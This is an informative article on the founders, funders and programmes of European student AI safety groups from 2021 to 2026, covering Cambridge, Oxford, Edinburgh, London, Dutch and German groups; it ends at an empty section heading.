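# Organizers of European student AI safety groups, 2021 to 2026

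## What is a student AI safety group, and where did the European ones come from?

A student AI safety group is a university society whose organizers teach AI safety and help members start working on it. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and some, usually called AI governance, concerns laws, standards and institutions. Students and recent graduates have set up these groups at European universities since about 2021. Many organizers volunteer while studying, though some groups employ graduates.

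Members of a general AI society typically want to learn machine learning, build projects and meet employers, and unlike members of an AI safety group, they need not think AI is dangerous. AI safety groups are harder to distinguish from effective altruism (EA) societies. EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and its student societies discuss AI alongside global poverty, animal welfare and pandemics. Several AI safety groups began as reading groups inside these societies. Organizers had a practical reason to split off, since most computer science students do not associate the words "effective altruism" with computers.

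A student AI safety group can be small. In spring 2026, *Nottingham's Student-Run AI Safety Group*, the home page of the Nottingham society NAISI, listed one organizer for a technical course and another for a governance course. The sessions drew on material from larger organizations.

### From a first talk to a research programme

Student AI safety groups hold talks and socials, which require no commitment and let organizers meet students who might want to do more. Those students can then sign up for the group's introductory reading course. In the format most groups inherited, four to six people meet for an hour and a half each week, and a facilitator leads the discussion. Participants do about two and a half hours of reading and exercises at home before each meeting, and they don't need prior experience of machine learning. Groups often call this course a "fellowship", which is confusing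 because the paid research programmes that students may join later are also called fellowships.

After reading about AI safety, technically minded students often attend a bootcamp to learn to run experiments. ML4Good scheduled four in Europe for summer 2026 and looked for applicants who had already taken a first step, such as attending events at a local university group. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is longer and harder. Its roughly 30 participants spend four to five weeks in London, mostly programming in pairs. After an optional week on neural networks, they build a small language model and examine its inner workings, study reinforcement learning (training by reward), write tests of what models can do, and finish with a week-long project. Applicants need good Python skills and some university mathematics.

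The next step is a supervised project, in which an experienced researcher sets or approves a question and the student does much of the work. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, is the largest example. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it, counted 309 participants on 80 projects in autumn 2025. A 2026 round drew 6,000 applications for what Kairos expected to be well over 500 places.

Once the student has a project to show, they can apply for a full-time research programme. MATS pairs each fellow with a mentor in AI alignment, security or governance. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year, and that autumn it added a track for people who want to found organizations or do field-building, which means bringing people into a field and training them. ERA offers a paid research fellowship in Cambridge with tracks in technical safety, governance and the area between them. At LASR Labs in London, teams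 of three or four spend a week choosing a project and twelve weeks writing a paper under a supervisor.

| Programme | Length and place | Dates | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, London | 5 October–6 November 2026 | Travel, housing and food, no stipend |
| MATS | 12 weeks, mainly Berkeley and London | 19 January–10 April 2027 | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and computing |
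| ERA | 10 weeks, Cambridge | 18 January–26 March 2027 | Paid |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, London | 11 January–9 April 2027 | £15,000, plus food, flights and office space |

The three research programmes in the table are awkwardly timed for enrolled students. They closed applications within two weeks of one another in September 2026, and all run through the spring term. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* give the commitment as 40 hours a week, with part-time work possible only in some cases. Summer cohorts would suit undergraduates better. ERA scheduled one from 6 July to 11 September 2026, and MATS opens applications on 17 December for one that starts in June 2027.

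Not everyone takes the steps in this order, or takes all of them. LASR Labs has accepted current undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in physics or chemistry who had never worked on AI safety. For them, a student group was at most one possible way into the field. The existence of these steps also doesn't show that the groups cause their members to go further.

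### The Cambridge reading course

The weekly reading course at the centre of these groups came out of a reading group that was not working. In 2020 that group, which met to discuss papers, was the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge. Newcomers could not follow and did not come back, and the regulars kept having to explain the same ideas. People who wanted to learn the subject alone were usually told to read everything on a specialist web forum or ask researchers for a call, which suited confident people with a lot of spare time.

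In November 2020 an organizer at EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at the university. Ngo offered to write a structured curriculum, which became AGI Safety Fundamentals, later renamed AI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.) The pilot ran from January to March 2021 with ten students, all leaders of local AI safety groups around the world. Ngo and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, each led a group of five for seven weeks. The organizers chose group leaders because they wanted people who could facilitate later rounds.

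*AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, a version of the syllabus posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, explains the choice of readings. One reading is an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argues that general methods using large amounts of computation eventually work best. According to the syllabus, this matters for safety because such methods leave less to human design, so developers might build an AGI while knowing very little about how it thinks.

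For the second round, in summer 2021, the organizers expected about 50 applications and received around 260. They accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators. Lockdowns may explain some of the demand, since people were looking for things to do online. Participants met over video for seven weeks and could then spend four more weeks on their own project. About 120 attended at least three quarters of the discussions, which is a good rate for a free online course.

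The course's organizers later founded BlueDot Impact, which says over 10,000 people have taken its courses. BlueDot says the reading groups started in 2021 and its "first AI safety course" in 2022. The 2022 date fits the new organization, but EA Cambridge had already run the course twice by then, so the course itself is better dated to 2021.

In the course's third round, in early 2022, EA Cambridge split it into a technical track and a governance track, helped arrange in-person groups, and offered its materials and advice to anyone who wanted to run a local version. This was an important change for student groups elsewhere, because organizers no longer had to know the field well enough to design a course themselves. By that spring, organizers at nine universities, including Oxford and Cambridge, had run the technical track.

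Some people in the field doubted that the course was a good idea. One objection was that serious newcomers could already teach themselves from the original papers and posts, though this took months and depended on happening to find the right material. The other was that a course about AGI would inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organizers replied that most applicants expressed an interest in safety, and that everyone had heard of AGI anyway after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The first reply is somewhat weak, because applicants to a safety course have an obvious reason to express an interest in safety. The second is stronger, but it could not have answered the objection in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

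### The call for university groups

In a 2022 EA Forum post making the case for student groups, an organizer argued that AI safety needed many more people, in operations and communications as well as research, and that universities were a good place to find them because students are still choosing careers. Most students, even those interested in AI, had never heard of AI safety. There were more than 80 EA university groups worldwide, but the organizer knew of only 16 groups that ran a substantial AI safety programme.

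Starting one seemed to take little work. The syllabus and a guide for facilitators already existed, so the organizer had to make an application form, advertise to computer science students and lead the discussions. The author suggested that ten or more hours of engagement with AI safety was enough preparation. Anyone too busy to start one could spend a couple of hours advertising the online course from Cambridge.

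The main example came from Georgia Tech in the United States, where 33 people took the course in spring 2022. About 15 of them said they now planned to work in AI safety. Such plans are weak evidence of what they went on to do, and the post did not compare them with similar students who had not taken the course. There was better evidence that advertising a course on AI safety reached students whom the university's EA group had not, since about 30 of the 33 had had no previous contact with the group.

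The five European groups on the author's list were all at British universities: Oxford, Cambridge, Warwick, Imperial College and the London School of Economics. Only Oxford's had AI safety in its name, and the other four were EA groups with an AI safety programme. The list covered only groups the author knew of, so it may have missed some in mainland Europe. Still, it fits the view that in Britain these groups grew largely out of EA societies. By November 2022 the author's worldwide count had risen to about 30.

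The post also warned that careless organizers could make AI safety sound absurd and put off the people they hoped to attract. They could even make things worse, because a student who heard that AGI was close and would be enormously valuable, but didn't take in the part about danger, might help to build it. The post advised organizers to start small, ask someone for feedback before giving a talk or emailing a whole department, and stay in touch with more experienced organizers.

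This is in some tension with the post's advice on publicity. The post recommended leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) out of advertisements to sound more mainstream, and described how Georgia Tech had drawn students with cutting-edge deep learning research and a free book. Publicity of that kind will attract some people who care about deep learning and not much about safety. The author could fairly reply that seven weeks of discussion can change their minds, but that depends heavily on the facilitator, who might have only those ten hours of preparation.

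### Who pays for the groups and advises them

Volunteers can run a reading course for almost nothing, but groups need money for food, rooms and staff. From 2022 their main funder was Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its University Organizer Fellowship replaced an earlier scheme at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy said at the launch that the funder wanted to support a much wider set of student groups, including ones devoted to AI safety.

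Open Philanthropy's funding was generous by the standards of student societies. It typically paid British undergraduates £15 to £19 an hour for organizing and full-time organizers in Britain £4,000 to £5,000 a month. Rates elsewhere in Europe depended on local costs. Group budgets commonly ran from $2,000 to $40,000 a year. By April 2024 Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.9 million in all, including support for Cambridge, Bern and Chalmers in Sweden. That total includes EA groups and others, so it overstates what went to AI safety.

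The fellowship closed on 22 July 2025. Open Philanthropy handed most of its AI safety groups to Kairos, founded in 2024, saying that organizers needed more active support than a grantmaker could give. Kairos now runs the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives each new group $500 to start, then a budget that the organizers draft with a mentor, usually someone who has run a group. Groups with no legal entity receive the money on a card with a spending cap instead of through a student's bank account. Kairos promised to fund groups at similar levels, but Pathfinder offers stipends only to some graduate students, whereas the old fellowship paid undergraduates by the hour.

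The funding still comes from Coefficient Giving, which gave Kairos $50 million in 2026 for two years of work. By then, Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100, and Kairos planned to pay regional organizers who would each look after several groups.

European groups can use most of this. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* invited applications from students running AI safety or policy groups "around the world", with a deadline of 28 July 2026. Pathfinder also publishes praise from organizers at Oxford, Durham and Turin, though at least one of them was describing the mentoring scheme that came before it. Experienced organizers who want funding without a mentor can apply for a separate Pathfinder Support Grant. Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* page still directs organizations with full-time staff to its general application form. EA societies have to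 go to the Centre for Effective Altruism instead.

Help with starting a new group is more concentrated in the United States. In 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, began searching for students who might start groups at universities that lack one. Its organizers think such students hold back because a new group takes time and because it is uncomfortable to become "the AI safety person" on campus alone. Both obstacles would apply equally in Europe, but every university on the initiative's priority list is in the United States.

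The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) comes closest to filling that gap. Researchers and organizers founded it in 2023, with a board of temporary volunteers, because the continent's groups had so little contact with one another. It mainly helps student groups by taking on some of their work. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) invited local groups to join a shared introductory course from 26 January to 1 March 2026. ENAIS would handle applications, scheduling and facilitator training, while local organizers advertised the course, looked for facilitators and held meetups if they wanted to. Organizers could expect to spend at most three hours a week on the course once it had begun. In recent cohorts, 54% of participants had finished.

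A second programme ran from 31 August to 1 November 2026. ENAIS's *Applications Open* said local organizers could apply to this one too, on a rolling basis, but participants needed some background, so the programme could not replace a beginners' course. ENAIS has much less money than Kairos. When a reader asked whether facilitators on the winter course would be paid, ENAIS replied that it could not afford to pay them. EA Cambridge had offered its facilitators £800 each four years earlier.

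## Who founded and led the groups at Cambridge, Oxford, Edinburgh and London?

### Cambridge

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) started in September 2022, about a year and a half after EA Cambridge finished the pilot of its reading course. Hannah Erlebach ran it as its only full-time organizer until summer 2023. It is not clear whether Erlebach also founded it. In a notice looking for a successor, Erlebach (2023) listed the group's activities as introductory reading groups, a programme of supervised group projects and two machine learning bootcamps.

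CAISH depended heavily on one person, Erlebach, who was leaving to work on other things. Anyone who wanted the job had to apply to Open Philanthropy for funding by 21 July, hear back in early August and start in September. If nobody suitable had applied, CAISH would have begun the academic year without staff. The group continued, but public sources don't show who took over.

By early 2025 CAISH had two full-time organizers and wanted a third. One of the two, Harrison Gietz, was a mathematics graduate who had been there for about six months and was now co-director. In *What I love about AI safety fieldbuilding at Cambridge* (2025), which advertised the new post, he argued that organizers often shape the field more than individual researchers do, for example by choosing who becomes a mentor. Gietz was recruiting, so he had reason to be enthusiastic, but the example is fair because a mentor's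 interests decide what a whole team of newcomers works on. He later directed the ERA fellowship and then joined the grantmaker Longview, where he investigates possible AI grants, according to Longview's *Harrison Gietz*.

Zach Liu, an engineering student at Cambridge, ran CAISH's student committee for a couple of years. He also took part in ARENA and in CAISH's research programme. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) lists him with a project on using reinforcement learning to make models behave morally over long interactions. CAISH's leaders in 2026 are harder to identify, as Cambridge SU, the students' union, describes the group's activities but names no officers.

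### Meridian and the money

In 2023 CAISH members used Meridian as a co-working office in central Cambridge. By February 2025 Meridian Impact, a community interest company (a British legal form for businesses that serve a public purpose), employed CAISH's staff, helped with operations and could sponsor visas. It offered about £45,000 to £56,000 a year, close to what Open Philanthropy's fellowship had paid full-time organizers in Britain. Meridian's main advantage for an organizer was therefore security, although the post advertised in February initially ran only until June, with a strong likelihood of renewal.

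In July 2025 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2025) advertised for a technical programme manager on a six- to twelve-month contract. By then more than 100 people worked from the hub's offices on AI safety, biosecurity and related problems. Students at its events could meet professionals in these fields, an opportunity few student societies can offer.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £164,884 (about $209,765) to CAISH for events, programmes, fellowships, retreats, salaries and other expenses. By this point CAISH was much closer to a small charity than to a student society. Open Philanthropy does not state what period the grant covered. At the salaries CAISH offered in 2025, the grant would have paid two organizers for a year and left £50,000 to £75,000 for everything else, before employer's taxes.

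### What CAISH runs

In early 2025, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub offered beginners a six-week course, the *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*, that differed from the usual reading group. Participants first attended one to three introductory workshops and completed assignments. Those who did well enough could then choose from a range of technical and policy workshops, and had to attend at least four to finish. The course took three to five hours a week. Filtering people halfway through reserves the specialist speakers for students who are likely to use what they learn, but it may also put off slower starters.

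MARS, originally Mentorship for Alignment Research Students, is for people who want to try research. Small teams work part-time on a project under an experienced researcher. Applicants first fill in a general form, and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) asks some of them for a coding test or a written assignment. Those who get through then apply to particular mentors, who can set their own questions, interviews or tests. The *MARS 4.0 Participant Application* said this second stage could take up to two hours per mentor. Mentors decide whom to take, and CAISH encouraged mentors to withdraw if they found nobody they wanted to work with.

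The teams spend the first week together, planning their projects, attending workshops and hearing outside speakers. CAISH provides accommodation and meals. Everyone then goes home and works remotely for two or three months, usually for 8 to 15 hours a week. In the second round, according to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 2.0*, teams met their mentors and research managers weekly and presented their results at the end. Participants are volunteers, but mentors in the third round could claim $30 an hour for about ten hours in the first week and a weekly meeting after that.

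| Round | Dates | In-person week |
|---|---|---|
| MARS 2.0 | 13 January–15 April 2025 | Cambridge, from 13 January |
| MARS 3.0 | 7 July–late September 2025 | Cambridge, 7–13 July |
| MARS 4.0 | 1 December 2025–early or mid-February 2026 | Cambridge |
| MARS V | July–October 2026 | Oxford, mid-July |

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2025) said in its announcement of the third round that the in-person week was the main difference between MARS and the remote programme SPAR. Mentors and participants had told CAISH that the week gave their projects momentum. This seems plausible, because three months of remote work at eight hours a week is only about 100 hours, and a team of strangers could easily spend a good part of that getting organized. The part-time format also suits enrolled students much better than the full-time research programmes do.

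For the fifth round, CAISH planned more than 20 projects with two to four people on each, so roughly 40 to 80 people could have taken part. The round also included two to four weeks of preparatory work and a computing budget of at least $2,000 per team, according to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's event listing, *MARS V* (2026). CAISH did not give the size of the earlier rounds when it announced them.

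The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) forwarded CAISH's invitation to its students. One of the projects used category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to model how agents reason about one another and how the reasoning of small agents combines into that of a group. Another was about scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. It used equations verified in Lean, a proof-checking language, as known right answers.

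By 2026 CAISH had changed "Students" in the name of its MARS programme to "Researchers". MARS had always accepted professionals, and by its second round it was also taking people from Oxford, London and abroad. A paper by a MARS team is therefore not necessarily evidence of what happens to Cambridge students who join CAISH.

The group's less formal contribution is harder to measure, but at least one case is documented. Geodesic Research, a Cambridge organization that studies how to make models' good behaviour survive later training, thanked CAISH for hosting the talk where one of its incoming researchers met someone already at Geodesic. It also thanked the ERA fellowship for connecting two others to the team. Hosting a talk costs little, and an introduction that leads to a job is worth far more. However, the two might have met anyway in a city with so many AI safety researchers, and Geodesic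 already had ties to CAISH, since it developed inside Meridian Impact before spinning out.

### Oxford's first group

Oxford students founded the OxAI Safety Hub in January 2022, eight months before CAISH. They set it up inside OxAI, the university's student AI society.

The names of the hub's founders are not on public record. Its earliest known leader is Catherine Brewer, then an undergraduate in philosophy, politics and economics (PPE), who listed their role as team lead on a public profile. Open Philanthropy recommended the hub's first known grant, £10,540 to Brewer, and described the hub as new. The grant shows that Brewer was responsible for the hub early on, but not that they founded it. Brewer later spent a summer as a research fellow at GovAI, which studies AI governance. Coefficient Giving's *Catherine Brewer* records that they joined Open Philanthropy in July 2024, where they work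 on AI governance and policy.

In an account published later in 2022, the founders reported nine talks that each drew 24 to 73 people. On average, 69% of the audience had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Another 65 people signed up for the AI safety reading course, in 11 cohorts. The founders also ran "Labs", in which students did research projects that needed only about an hour a week from an expert supervisor. They thought this format would be especially useful if the field was short of mentors, because each mentor could support more newcomers.

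The founders' main lesson was that it helped to launch as part of an AI group instead of an EA group. Publicity aimed at people interested in AI reached a much larger technical audience than earlier publicity about EA had, and the founders found it "surprisingly easy" to interest this audience in safety. The drawback they saw was that people who already liked AI tended to think alike. They also attributed much of the talks' value to the socials afterwards.

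These numbers are encouraging for a group's first months, but they mostly measure interest. The account doesn't show how many people finished the course. Stronger evidence is that at least two people on a summer bootcamp run by Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in California, had never come across AI safety or EA before attending the hub's events that spring.

The founders later added a note saying they no longer endorsed everything in the account and had changed their objectives and thinking significantly. They also made the longer document behind it private. The one objective they had openly begun to reconsider was increasing the "number and quality" of technical people pursuing careers in AI safety research. The attendance figures are unaffected, but the founders didn't say which lessons they had given up, so other organizers should be careful about copying the Oxford model from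 this account alone.

### The Oxford AI Safety Initiative

In summer 2024 OxAI's safety and governance team left the society to form the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). Gracie Green and Nick Marsh co-founded it. Marsh took leave from a computer science and philosophy degree to work with the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. OAISI lists Green as a former member and doesn't mention any later work.

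The team wanted an organization devoted to AI safety because it believed that many capable people in Oxford had not yet heard of the field or weren't working in it. OAISI's original statement of this aim put particular emphasis on undergraduates. The newer version, *About Us*, leaves out that emphasis, which suits a group whose events now also draw graduate students and working researchers.

Rohan Selva-Radov, a PPE undergraduate, was president in 2024–25 while working on AI safety investments at Macroscopic Ventures, a non-profit grantmaker. James Lester, a master's student in economics, took over for 2025–26, and Selva-Radov stayed on as an adviser. Lester had become worried about AI through the EA community at Cambridge in 2022. In 2024 he held an ERA fellowship to study "risk compensation", the possibility that safety measures achieve less than expected because they encourage companies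 to release models more recklessly, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster.

Juliana Eberschlag, a philosophy graduate from Queen's University in Canada, was OAISI's programme manager in 2025–26 and worked on operations and programme design. OAISI does not appear to have published a list of committee members for 2026–27.

OAISI's regular programme has included an introductory fellowship, a reading group on AI control (ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm) and Thursday project evenings with pizza in the computer science department. On Mondays, it held a dinner for researchers to discuss new technical work. OAISI advises members who know the basics to apply for outside programmes, including SPAR and Cambridge's MARS, so it doesn't have to supply a mentor for every student or set up its own version of MARS.

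### ARBOx

OAISI itself runs ARBOx, the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford, which teaches a shortened version of ARENA's syllabus in two weeks. Applicants need some linear algebra, Python and knowledge of AI safety, but they don't have to be Oxford students. The course is free and includes daily lunch, as well as accommodation for people from outside Oxford.

Participants have lectures in the morning and program in pairs in the afternoon, with help from teaching assistants. They build GPT-2 small from scratch. It is an early OpenAI language model, tiny by current standards. Because they have written each part, they know where to look when they start on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One technique they learn is the steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, such as making its answers more cheerful.

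Participants also get a brief introduction to reinforcement learning, including its use to train models on human preferences, and replicate some published research. For the fourth round, OAISI suggested emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. This suits a short course because the result is surprising and participants can test it on a small model.

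OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* (2024) announced the first round for 6 to 17 January 2025. The second ran from 30 June to 11 July, according to OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* (2025). The third probably took place in January 2026, and the fourth was scheduled for 28 June to 10 July 2026. OAISI planned a second stream for the fourth round, aimed at people interested in communication, forecasting, grantmaking or starting organizations, but dropped it before the course began.

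ARBOx's two weeks are short for the amount of material. Lester, who helped with admissions and strategy for the second and third rounds, defended the length, saying it lets the bootcamp fit between New Year and the start of Oxford's term, but accepted that people with more time would usually learn more from five weeks of ARENA. On this view, ARBOx is mainly for people who can't spare five weeks, including most students during the academic year.

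### Edinburgh

AI Safety Hub Edinburgh (AISHED) has been active since at least October 2022, when David Krueger gave the first talk it lists. It holds a discussion group every Tuesday evening and has run an introductory fellowship using BlueDot Impact's alignment course. The group gives a shared email address and a link to its online chat, but it doesn't name a founder or organizer, and its EA Forum profile doesn't either.

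The group attracted very prominent speakers for its size, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. The list has 13 talks for 2023, one for 2024 (Bengio's, in March) and then none until four in September and October 2025. Student groups often go quiet when a key organizer graduates, and that may have happened here. AISHED may instead have kept meeting but stopped updating the list, or held its discussion group without inviting speakers.

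### London

London's AI safety activity began inside an EA society. In 2022 Francis Rhys Ward, a doctoral student, helped direct the EA group at Imperial College, which held a weekly AI safety reading group for 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in computing. The group gave away more than 100 books and took 11 members on a retreat to work on entries for a research contest about getting AI systems to reveal what they know. Ward also lectured on long-term AI risk in the university's AI ethics module, which reached students outside the EA group. Ward's Future of Life Institute profile, *Francis Rhys Ward*, describes doctoral research on the incentives that AI agents have to manipulate people.

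A reading group that relies on doctoral students is vulnerable when they finish. London's student EA groups had struggled to keep organizers, according to Arcadia Impact, a charity that began as the London EA Hub and changed its name around the start of 2024. Arcadia responded by employing staff who could support students at several universities at once. It mentored the organizers of EA groups at Imperial, University College London (UCL), King's College London and the London School of Economics (LSE), and ran a separate project, Safe AI London, for people interested in AI safety.

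Safe AI London focused its publicity on technical courses at Imperial and UCL. It ran reading groups on technical safety and governance, helped people learn machine learning, and offered short research projects, including a London version of MARS. Safe AI London's *Hackathon* describes a weekend hackathon that the group held with Apart Research, another AI safety organization, for people who wanted to start companies. Arcadia advertised for a head of AI safety to lead this work, but did not publicly name any of the student organizers it supported.

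Erin Robertson founded and co-directed Arcadia. She had earlier started the EA group at the University of Bristol. At Arcadia she ran LASR Labs and helped set up a research team, while the staff grew from two to more than 20 in three and a half years. In May 2026 she joined the funder Coefficient Giving to work on technical AI safety, according to its page *Erin Robertson*.

Brewer, Gietz and Robertson all moved from running groups or programmes to working for funders. Organizers learn to judge people and projects, which is much of what a grantmaker does. But funders publish their employees' biographies, so organizers who joined them are easier to trace than those who took ordinary software jobs. These three examples therefore don't show that organizing usually leads to a career in AI safety.

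*Organisers*, from King's AI Reading Group, lists Israel Mason-Williams, a doctoral student who had completed a fellowship in AI policy, and Helen Yannakoudakis, a senior lecturer who supervises Mason-Williams's research. Members meet online to present papers or try out ideas for experiments. The group covers reinforcement learning, the robustness of neural networks and other topics as well as AI safety, so it is closer to a research seminar than to a society that introduces students to AI safety. Having a lecturer as co-organizer should make it easier for the group to continue after the current doctoral students leave.

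## Who built the groups in the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland?

### Delft and Amsterdam

The first Dutch groups began around the same time as the hubs in Oxford and Cambridge, but most relied on volunteers for years. The Delft AI Safety Initiative (DAISI) was about four months old in spring 2023, when Jan Wehner, a master's student in computer science, described it in the *Humans of TU Delft* series in Delta, the university's newspaper. Wehner ran the group with four other students. The five had met through a shared interest in AI risk, so they probably founded DAISI together, although Wehner didn't call himself a founder.

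By then DAISI had 20 to 30 active members and was running its AI Safety Fundamentals course for the second time. It held a weekly "deep dive" into a single topic and had organized two hackathons. At one, participants had to design and build a test of whether an AI system is safe to release. Wehner hoped to go into safety research. Patrik Bartak, who helped coordinate the Delft group and facilitated its reading groups, went into technical research, and now advises the group in Amsterdam, according to AISA's list of its people.

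Doctoral students at the University of Amsterdam founded AISA, the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam, in September 2023. One of them, Leonard Bereska, called the rapid progress of language models a "wake-up call" in an interview (Stoop, 2024, *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary*). The university's AI courses did not yet cover AI safety, so Bereska asked lecturers one by one to include it. Several agreed, which surprised him. Lectures in ordinary courses reach students who would never sign up for a society. AISA grew from a handful of researchers to 60 students and doctoral students in its first year.

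AISA now has a director, Andreea Ioana Chivu, and two co-directors. Julia Belloni, a master's student in AI, looks after research strategy, and Ana Paula Castillo, who has a background in marketing and behavioural science, handles communication. The group has continued under new leadership, and Bereska has stayed involved by supervising master's students who work on interpretability.

In early 2026, AI Safety Amsterdam offered a technical course and a governance course, using its own facilitators and BlueDot's curriculum. It also runs hackathons and a weekly lunch, and helps students find thesis supervisors. In 2024, Bereska hoped to start a mentoring programme. The closest thing to it is the group's *Research Hub*, which matches students with supervisors but so far lists only one supervisor and one unfinished project.

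### Groningen, Utrecht, Tilburg and Eindhoven

The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) does not name its founders. Populer's company listing, *AI Safety Initiative Groningen*, gives 2022 as the founding year. That is weak evidence by itself, but it fits AISIG's statement in autumn 2024 that it had been teaching AI Safety Fundamentals for two years.

More than 40 students had taken that course when AISIG replaced it with AI Safety, Ethics and Society, written by the Center for AI Safety. The new syllabus covers malicious use, accidents and people's growing dependence on AI as well as loss of control over AI systems. Most applicants had a technical or legal background, so the organizers divided them into a technical cohort and a governance cohort. Participants in both cohorts read for two to four hours a week, meet for two hours and finish with a project, according to AISIG's *Courses*.

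AISIG's organizers also thought Groningen offered too few opportunities to study a single topic in depth. In November 2024 they started three research and discussion groups, open to students at any level of experience. The groups were to meet every two weeks, each with at least one expert or experienced student. AISIG's *Research & Discussion Groups* describes one on interpretability, one on governance and privacy, and one on "neuralignment", the idea that knowledge of the brain could help people align AI.

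Alexander Müller, an AI student at Groningen, led the neuralignment group from the start. He had first encountered AISIG when he took its technical course, and he became its co-director in August 2025, according to his CV (Müller, 2025). By the end of that year he was supervising three research projects in the group. He also helped write EU-Agent-Bench, a test of how often AI agents break EU law. Müller's path took less than two years and illustrates how a group can train its own successors, though most participants will not want to run one.

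The other Dutch groups are less well documented. The Tilburg AI Safety Initiative focuses on governance. Organizers in Eindhoven hosted hackathons designed by Apart Research, and Utrecht had a group by 2023. None of the three publicly names a founder.

### The national coordination forum

Until autumn 2023 these groups had only sporadic contact. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* (HenningB and Herbert, 2023) reports that organizers from Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven, Groningen and Utrecht began to meet as a national forum that autumn. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) joined them, as did two advocacy organizations, the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the largest training runs. Each sent one or two people. Independent Dutch researchers and groups working on AI policy were absent.

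HenningB and Herbert also asked organizers how many people had finished the introductory course or attended a hackathon:

| City | Finished the course | Attended a hackathon |
|---|---|---|
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |

Having 162 course graduates is impressive for groups run largely by volunteers. Hackathons were mostly a Delft activity. A video talk and question session with OpenAI researchers that year drew far more people, over 1,500 across four universities. Jelle Donders, who led it, is now working towards a Dutch AI Security Institute, according to Foresight Institute's *Jelle Donders*.

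The organizers thus had little trouble attracting beginners. They were much less able to offer people something to do after the course, since the Netherlands had few jobs in AI safety and few senior researchers willing to mentor. The forum set four priorities:

- find activities for people who had finished the introductory course
- work out how to approach established academics
- hold a national advocacy event together
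- increase the groups' capacity to run things

The members set provisional targets for the first three. They wanted to try three follow-up activities, such as a mentorship programme, by the end of June 2024, and to have a strategy for academics by the end of March. They also wanted the national event to attract at least 200 people.

Small working groups were supposed to do this, but by the second meeting it was clear that the forum's members, who were overstretched volunteers, had no time to join them. The forum fell back on sharing information and discussing problems. The shortage named in the fourth priority had kept the forum from achieving the other three. Meeting regularly may still have been useful, because organizers had complained that groups didn't tell one another about opportunities.

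Two national organizations have appeared since. The Dutch Network for AI Safety launched at an Amsterdam meetup it hosted with BlueDot Impact and EA Netherlands (BlueDot Impact, *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*). It existed by December 2025, when Müller gave a workshop with someone from the network on running a student group, according to his CV. Müller pushed for a national organization while co-directing AISIG, and he now directs one, Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN). SAIN probably dates from 2026, since his CV from the end of December 2025 doesn't mention it.

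SAIN grew out of the Groningen group and has chapters in Groningen, Utrecht and Amsterdam. According to Müller, more than 100 students have taken its course across at least nine cohorts, and its research hub has four experienced supervisors. SAIN has also worked with Westerkwartier, a municipality near Groningen, on rules for its use of AI. It is less clear how much the chapters share. Müller counts AISA as one of them, but AISA has kept its own name and directors.

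The change has brought more technical teaching to Utrecht. SAIN Utrecht's *AI Safety Technical Course 4* was a lecture on training language models by reinforcement learning, including GRPO, a method that scores several answers to the same question against one another. To receive a certificate, participants had to attend in person and complete programming notebooks based partly on ARENA's. SAIN Utrecht also scheduled a beginners' workshop for 1 September 2026, where people would try to make a chatbot break its safety rules, with no coding or mathematics required.

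### Student groups in Germany

AI Safety Aachen describes itself as student-led and runs free courses, hackathons and discussions that are open to anyone. Neither the group nor Safe AI Germany, which published a biography of the founder, gives the founder's name. According to the biography, the founder studied computer science, also helped organize the city's EA group, and received a community-building grant from Open Philanthropy and later a Pathfinder support grant.

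Manon Kempermann, who studied data science and AI, founded AI Safety Saarland. For its first event, the group invited Jan Kirchner, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, to introduce the subject in Saarbrücken and online. Kempermann has organized a talk with Anthropic that drew over 300 people, probably this one. The group also planned a fellowship and a research programme for its first semester. The research programme paired students from different subjects with mentors, and Kempermann later expanded it nationally. By early 2026 Kempermann was mentoring other organizers through Pathfinder and writing a thesis at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems on provoking AI agents into misaligned behaviour to study it.

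Munich AI Alignment (MAIA) is a place for research, shared work and reading. It lists itself as a city group and names no founder. Tübingen also has a group. AI Safety Berlin differs from the student groups because it also serves professionals.

### Teaching through a shared course

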